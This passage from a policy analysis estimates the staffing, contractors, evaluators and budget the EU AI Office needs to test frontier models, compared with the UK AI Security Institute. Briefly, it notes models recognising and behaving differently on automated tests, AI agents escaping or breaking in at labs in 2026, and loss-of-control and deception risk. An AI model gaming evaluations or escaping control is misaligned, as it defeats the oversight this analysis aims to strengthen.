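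Senior posts also took a long time to fill. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, who helps evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024, and it was still vacant in September 2025. Politis reports that Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, now holds it.

The AI Office has still attracted strong people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. But a team of 38 is vulnerable to a few departures. If four specialists cover biological risk and two leave, the office loses half its expertise on that risk and may need most of a year to replace them.

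### Outside contracts and the Scientific Panel

The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks. Five of its six lots each cover one type of risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. For each, the contractor runs workshops on how harm could occur, builds evaluation tools, writes a reference procedure for risk assessments and monitors new developments. The sixth lot pays for software and infrastructure to run tests on AI agents. According to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*, the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

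At an assumed €1,000 per working day, €9.08 million would buy about 41 years of one person's work, though the real amount is smaller because part of the money goes on software. The contracted work is still a useful addition to a unit of 38 people, and contractors can employ people the Commission could not hire, such as non-EU citizens. METR, which provides technical assistance to the AI Office, is based in California.

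Contractors can test a model and explain the results, but officials still have to decide whether a company has broken the law. Those officials also have to understand the contractors' work well enough to defend it if the company challenges it in court.

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office another source of advice. Its 60 independent experts this year elected Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to Uuk. The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, which can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model.

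The panel's sixty experts are part-time advisers. If each gave 20 days a year, the panel would supply 1,200 working days, equal to five or six full-time staff. National authorities can call on the same experts under Article 69. Members must be independent of AI providers, which is clearly right but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

The panel also needs evidence to issue a convincing alert, and the companies usually hold the most important evidence, such as test results for unreleased models. Article 91(3) lets the panel ask the Commission to request information from a provider, so the panel's ability to warn the AI Office depends partly on the AI Office's willingness to request that information.

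### The UK has more testers and less power

The UK AI Security Institute is the most natural comparison because it tests many of the same models. The table uses Transformer's figures for the institute and for both budgets.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff closest to model testing | 38 in the safety unit | About 90 technical staff |
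| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start |
| Nationality rules | EU citizens only | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Power to demand access to a model | Yes, since August 2026 | No |

The two budgets may cover different periods. The institute also has no law to enforce, so it can spend nearly all its time on research and testing. Even so, one country's institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's safety unit has people. The institute can pay above normal civil service rates, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

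The AI Office would gain more from copying these hiring rules than from a modest budget increase. Funding more posts doesn't help much if the best candidates are American or take another offer while they wait.

### The market for independent evaluators

Under the Code, companies choose the evaluators who do most of the outside testing, so the AI Office does not have to test every model itself. This works only if there are enough qualified evaluators. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, called the field of outside assessment "relatively nascent". In May 2026, Lawfare described the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own team.

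There is no official register of evaluators. The table lists some of the organisations that examined frontier models or incidents in 2026. It includes two public bodies, which companies cannot simply hire.

| Organisation | Type | Work in 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Studied Anthropic's research and investigated the Hugging Face breach | Relies on companies for access and also helps the AI Office |
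| SecureBio | Specialist in biological risk | Tested GPT-6.2 Astra and its safeguards | Covers one part of one specified risk |
| Redwood Research | AI safety organisation | Investigated the Hugging Face breach with METR | Investigating an incident is different from testing a model before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government body | Tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Companies can decline to take part |
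| ENISA | EU agency | Tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Covers cybersecurity only |

Apollo Research adds expertise in deception, which matters for assessing loss-of-control risk. None of these organisations specialises in harmful manipulation. Testing for it often requires experiments on whether conversations with a model change human subjects' beliefs, and these are hard to fit into the weeks before a release.

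The organisations are also small relative to the companies they examine. METR's study of Anthropic was unusually deep, yet it used only about two and a half full-time staff. Running a similar study at Google or OpenAI at the same time would have required another team of about that size.

Even METR, which relies on donations, has ties to both a provider and the regulator. Some of its staff work in Anthropic's offices, and it assists the AI Office. If the Office wanted someone to check Anthropic's Model Report, METR would be one of the best-qualified candidates, but these ties would make it one of the hardest to appoint.

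In a larger market, an evaluator with a conflict of interest would step aside. But suppose only three organisations could properly test a model for biological risk. If the provider had hired one and a second was advising a competitor, the AI Office would have one left, and no alternative if that one was busy. A complete ban on conflicts could therefore leave the Office with no evaluator, so it should require contractors to disclose their work for providers and should allow some conflicts under supervision.

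A shortage of evaluators also weakens the Code's requirement directly, because companies can more often honestly use the exception for those that cannot find one.

### How much work is there?

No official figure exists for the number of people needed to evaluate every systemic-risk model, but a rough estimate is possible. The main calculation is:

providers × major releases per year × specified risks × person-weeks per risk

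A person-week is one person's work for a week. The table gives a low and a high case, with the basis for each number.

| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of systemic-risk models | 6 | 12 | Assumption, because the Commission has published no list |
| Major releases per provider per year | 2 | 4 | Assumption; OpenAI's eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would mean almost five |
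| Risks per release | 4 | 4 | The four risks specified in the Code |
| Person-weeks to test one risk | 12 | 28 | Low: three people for the Code's 20 business days. High: the staff time METR spent at Anthropic |
| Person-weeks to review a Model Report | 4 | 12 | Assumption |
| Serious incidents per year | 10 | 50 | Assumption; OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had at least nine escapes or break-ins in 2026, though not all were reportable |
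| Person-weeks to review an incident | 4 | 8 | Assumption, including updates and the final report |

The low case could consist of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The high case adds other American companies and the Chinese developers. "Major releases" excludes minor versions that qualify for the Code's exception for similarly safe models. METR's study is a rare case in which the staff time is public, although it was not a model evaluation. A total of 28 person-weeks equals seven people working for four weeks.

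In the low case, testing takes 6 × 2 × 4 × 12 = 576 person-weeks a year. In the high case, it takes 12 × 4 × 4 × 28 = 5,376. If one person works 44 weeks a year, the results are:

| Work | Low: person-weeks | Low: full-time staff | High: person-weeks | High: full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluations | 576 | 13 | 5,376 | 122 |
| Reviewing Model Reports | 48 | 1 | 576 | 13 |
| Reviewing incident reports | 40 | 1 | 400 | 9 |
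| Total | 664 | 15 | 6,352 | 144 |

The high case is almost ten times the low one, mostly because each estimate multiplies three uncertain numbers. The calculation helps show where a shortage would appear first, but neither total is reliable as a forecast.

Any staff shortage would probably be among the evaluators. In the high case, evaluations would require 122 full-time staff, more than the UK AI Security Institute's entire technical staff in August 2025. They would also need the right expertise, since a virologist can't take over a hacking test when the cyber team is busy.

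Releases also tend to bunch, because companies respond to their competitors. If three companies each wanted outside tests in the same month, they would need 12 teams at once. With three people per team, that is 36 people, compared with an average of 13 over the year in the low case. With seven per team, it is 84. A company could avoid the worst of this by booking evaluators months ahead, but it would then have to keep to its release schedule.

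The AI Office's share is much smaller, at two people to review reports in the low case and 22 in the high case. But an office that only reads reports depends on the companies and the evaluators they choose. If it repeated a quarter of the evaluations itself, it would need about five people in the low case and 53 in the high case.

Its 38 safety staff could easily handle the low case but not the high case, especially as they also write guidance, develop tests, prepare requests for information and deal with complaints. If they could spend half their time reviewing reports, the unit would have the equivalent of 19 people for that work, slightly fewer than the 22 it would need even if it tested no models.

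### Pour Demain's target of 160 staff

A report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter on enforcement, found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter.

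The target covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, so it should be compared with the 72 people in the two enforcement units, not the AI Office's total staff of 145. To meet it, the office would have to add 88 people in about four years, or 22 a year. Its staff working on the AI Act grew from around 30 to 72 in roughly a year and a half, which is at least as fast as the target requires. The Commission would have to keep funding that growth.

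In the high case above, 22 of the 160 people would review reports and 34 would stay in the regulation and compliance unit. The other 104 could repeat about 85% of all the external evaluations, which is more than the AI Office would normally need to check. A staff of 160 might therefore be too large, but the estimate leaves out formal investigations, court cases and the copyright duties of more than 30 companies, any of which could occupy a large team for years.

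The target therefore looks generous for the present workload and reasonable for 2030 if companies keep releasing models this quickly. Transformer reports that Axel Voss argued in December 2024 for a higher number, at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units. In May 2026, Voss and four other members of the European Parliament, from different political groups, wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

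AI Founders concludes that, with so few officials, enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints. That is probably right for the smaller providers. The largest ones can expect regular attention even without complaints, because a regulator with little time will spend it on the companies whose models could do the most damage.

### Access, computing power, clearance and standards

More staff would achieve little without access to the models. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access" in its action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Since August, it can also demand access, but it must give reasons, and a company can dispute how much access the Commission needs.

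Testing agents also takes a lot of computing power. Suppose a hacking test has 200 tasks and the evaluator repeats each one ten times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. At €50 per attempt, the full test costs €100,000. The evaluator may want to repeat it with better tools or without safeguards. The Code requires companies to give their outside evaluators enough computing power. For independent tests, the AI Office has to arrange its own computing power or ask the provider for it, which lets the provider see how much testing the Office is doing.

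Some tests require classified information. An evaluator can't easily judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate without knowing facts that governments keep secret. EU officials generally obtain security clearance through their own national authorities, which takes time, and a foreign nonprofit may not be able to obtain it at all. For nuclear risks, the AI Office will probably have to rely on the few member states with the relevant expertise, especially France, the only member state with nuclear weapons.

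Evaluators also lack agreed standards. Two laboratories testing the same model for hacking ability may reach opposite conclusions if one allows it ten attempts and the other a hundred. The reference procedure in the Commission's tender and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could both help. Lawfare notes that the EU and the US work through the network with partners such as Britain, Japan and South Korea on common ways to test models and document the results.

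No one accredits evaluators. The Code describes the qualifications they need, but each company decides whether a particular evaluator has them. The AI Office will usually learn of a decision it disagrees with only after the tests are over and the model is on the market.

### Automated testing

Automation is the most tempting way to get more from the same number of people. Software can already run thousands of tests overnight, and an AI model can flag the worrying results. With its planned testing software, the AI Office could run the same benchmarks on every new model, which would be especially useful for routine updates.

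The main worry is that automated tests may be unreliable. Models increasingly recognise tests, and a standard automated test is probably easier to recognise than one a skilled person has designed for the occasion. A model that grades another model's answers can also share that model's blind spots, particularly if both come from the same company. Automated tests find known problems, so they may miss behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents, which did things OpenAI had not expected.

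Automation would also reduce only part of the staffing need. If it halved the work of testing, the evaluators in the high case would need 61 people instead of 122. The AI Office would still need its 22 reviewers, and perhaps more, because easier testing would produce more results to interpret.

### Sharing work between countries

Regulators could pool expertise and avoid repeating one another's tests. The staffing figures in the Council document are good evidence for pooling. The AI Office would need 53 posts for its new work on AI systems, but the total would be 117 if national authorities did that work. Poland chose a single new AI regulator for similar reasons, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, because specialists are scarce and it would be wasteful for every authority to hire its own.

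However, national authorities have little spare capacity to offer the AI Office. Only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their AI authorities by early 2026. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies.

The UK institute would be a much stronger partner. Uuk reports that in September Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. But confidentiality is a legal difficulty, because Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements, and the institute is not a regulator. Companies also give the institute access voluntarily. If they knew that its findings could lead to an EU fine, some might release a model without its tests, as Anthropic did with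 Claude Mythos 5.1.

The safest arrangement would be to share methods first. The institute could give the AI Office its test designs and software, and the Office could run the tests using its own legal powers. That would save months of development without passing on any company's secrets.

### Accredited private auditors

The EU could create an accreditation system for AI evaluators and auditors. National accreditation bodies already check the competence of laboratories that test many other products. An AI evaluator would have to show that it had qualified staff, secure computers and reliable methods, and it could lose its accreditation for poor work. AI companies would have less freedom to pick a lenient evaluator, and new evaluators would have a clear route into the market.

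Accreditation works best when there is a settled way to do the job, though, and the methods for testing frontier models change every few months. A standard detailed enough to show that an evaluator is competent could soon be out of date. Accreditation would also take work away from small nonprofits that do excellent tests but can't afford the paperwork, so the number of evaluators could fall in the first few years.

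Private auditors also compete with SecureBio and the AI Office for specialists such as biologists, and Illinois will add to the demand when its audit requirement begins in 2028. Large accounting firms have been cautious in their audits under the Digital Services Act, which is another reason not to rely on them to fill the gap. A light form of accreditation would be better at first. It would cover independence, security and staff qualifications but leave the choice of tests to the evaluator.

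### Fees on providers

Money is the easiest of these shortages to fix. At €1,000 a day, the estimated work would cost about €3 million a year in the low case and €32 million in the high case. Even the high case is well below the €58.2 million that the Commission charged the largest online platforms in 2025.

Chapter V has no such fee, so Parliament and the Council would have to add one. Charging every company the same amount would be unfair, because €2.6 million per company in the high case is trivial for Google but significant for a new entrant. A fee based on worldwide revenue, with a low minimum, would be fairer. The AI Office could pay evaluators with the money and assign them to companies itself.

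A regulator that depends on fees may hesitate to remove a large contributor from the market. The Commission could reduce this problem by fixing the budget in advance and adjusting the other companies' fees if one left. Timing is a harder problem because new legislation could take two years or more, and the AI Office would then have to use the money to recruit people who have better-paid offers elsewhere.

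Until then, the AI Office has to choose which providers and risks to test. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point. On the high-case figures, testing four releases a year from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for all four risks would take about 31 people. Testing them only for cyber offence would take about eight, which the AI Office could manage now with help from its contractors and ENISA.

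The drawback is that this year's incidents would determine what the Office looks for. Touzet warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible warning. A sensible compromise would be to test every major release from those three companies for cyber offence, and one release a year from each company for the other three risks. That would take about 13 people, a third of the safety unit.
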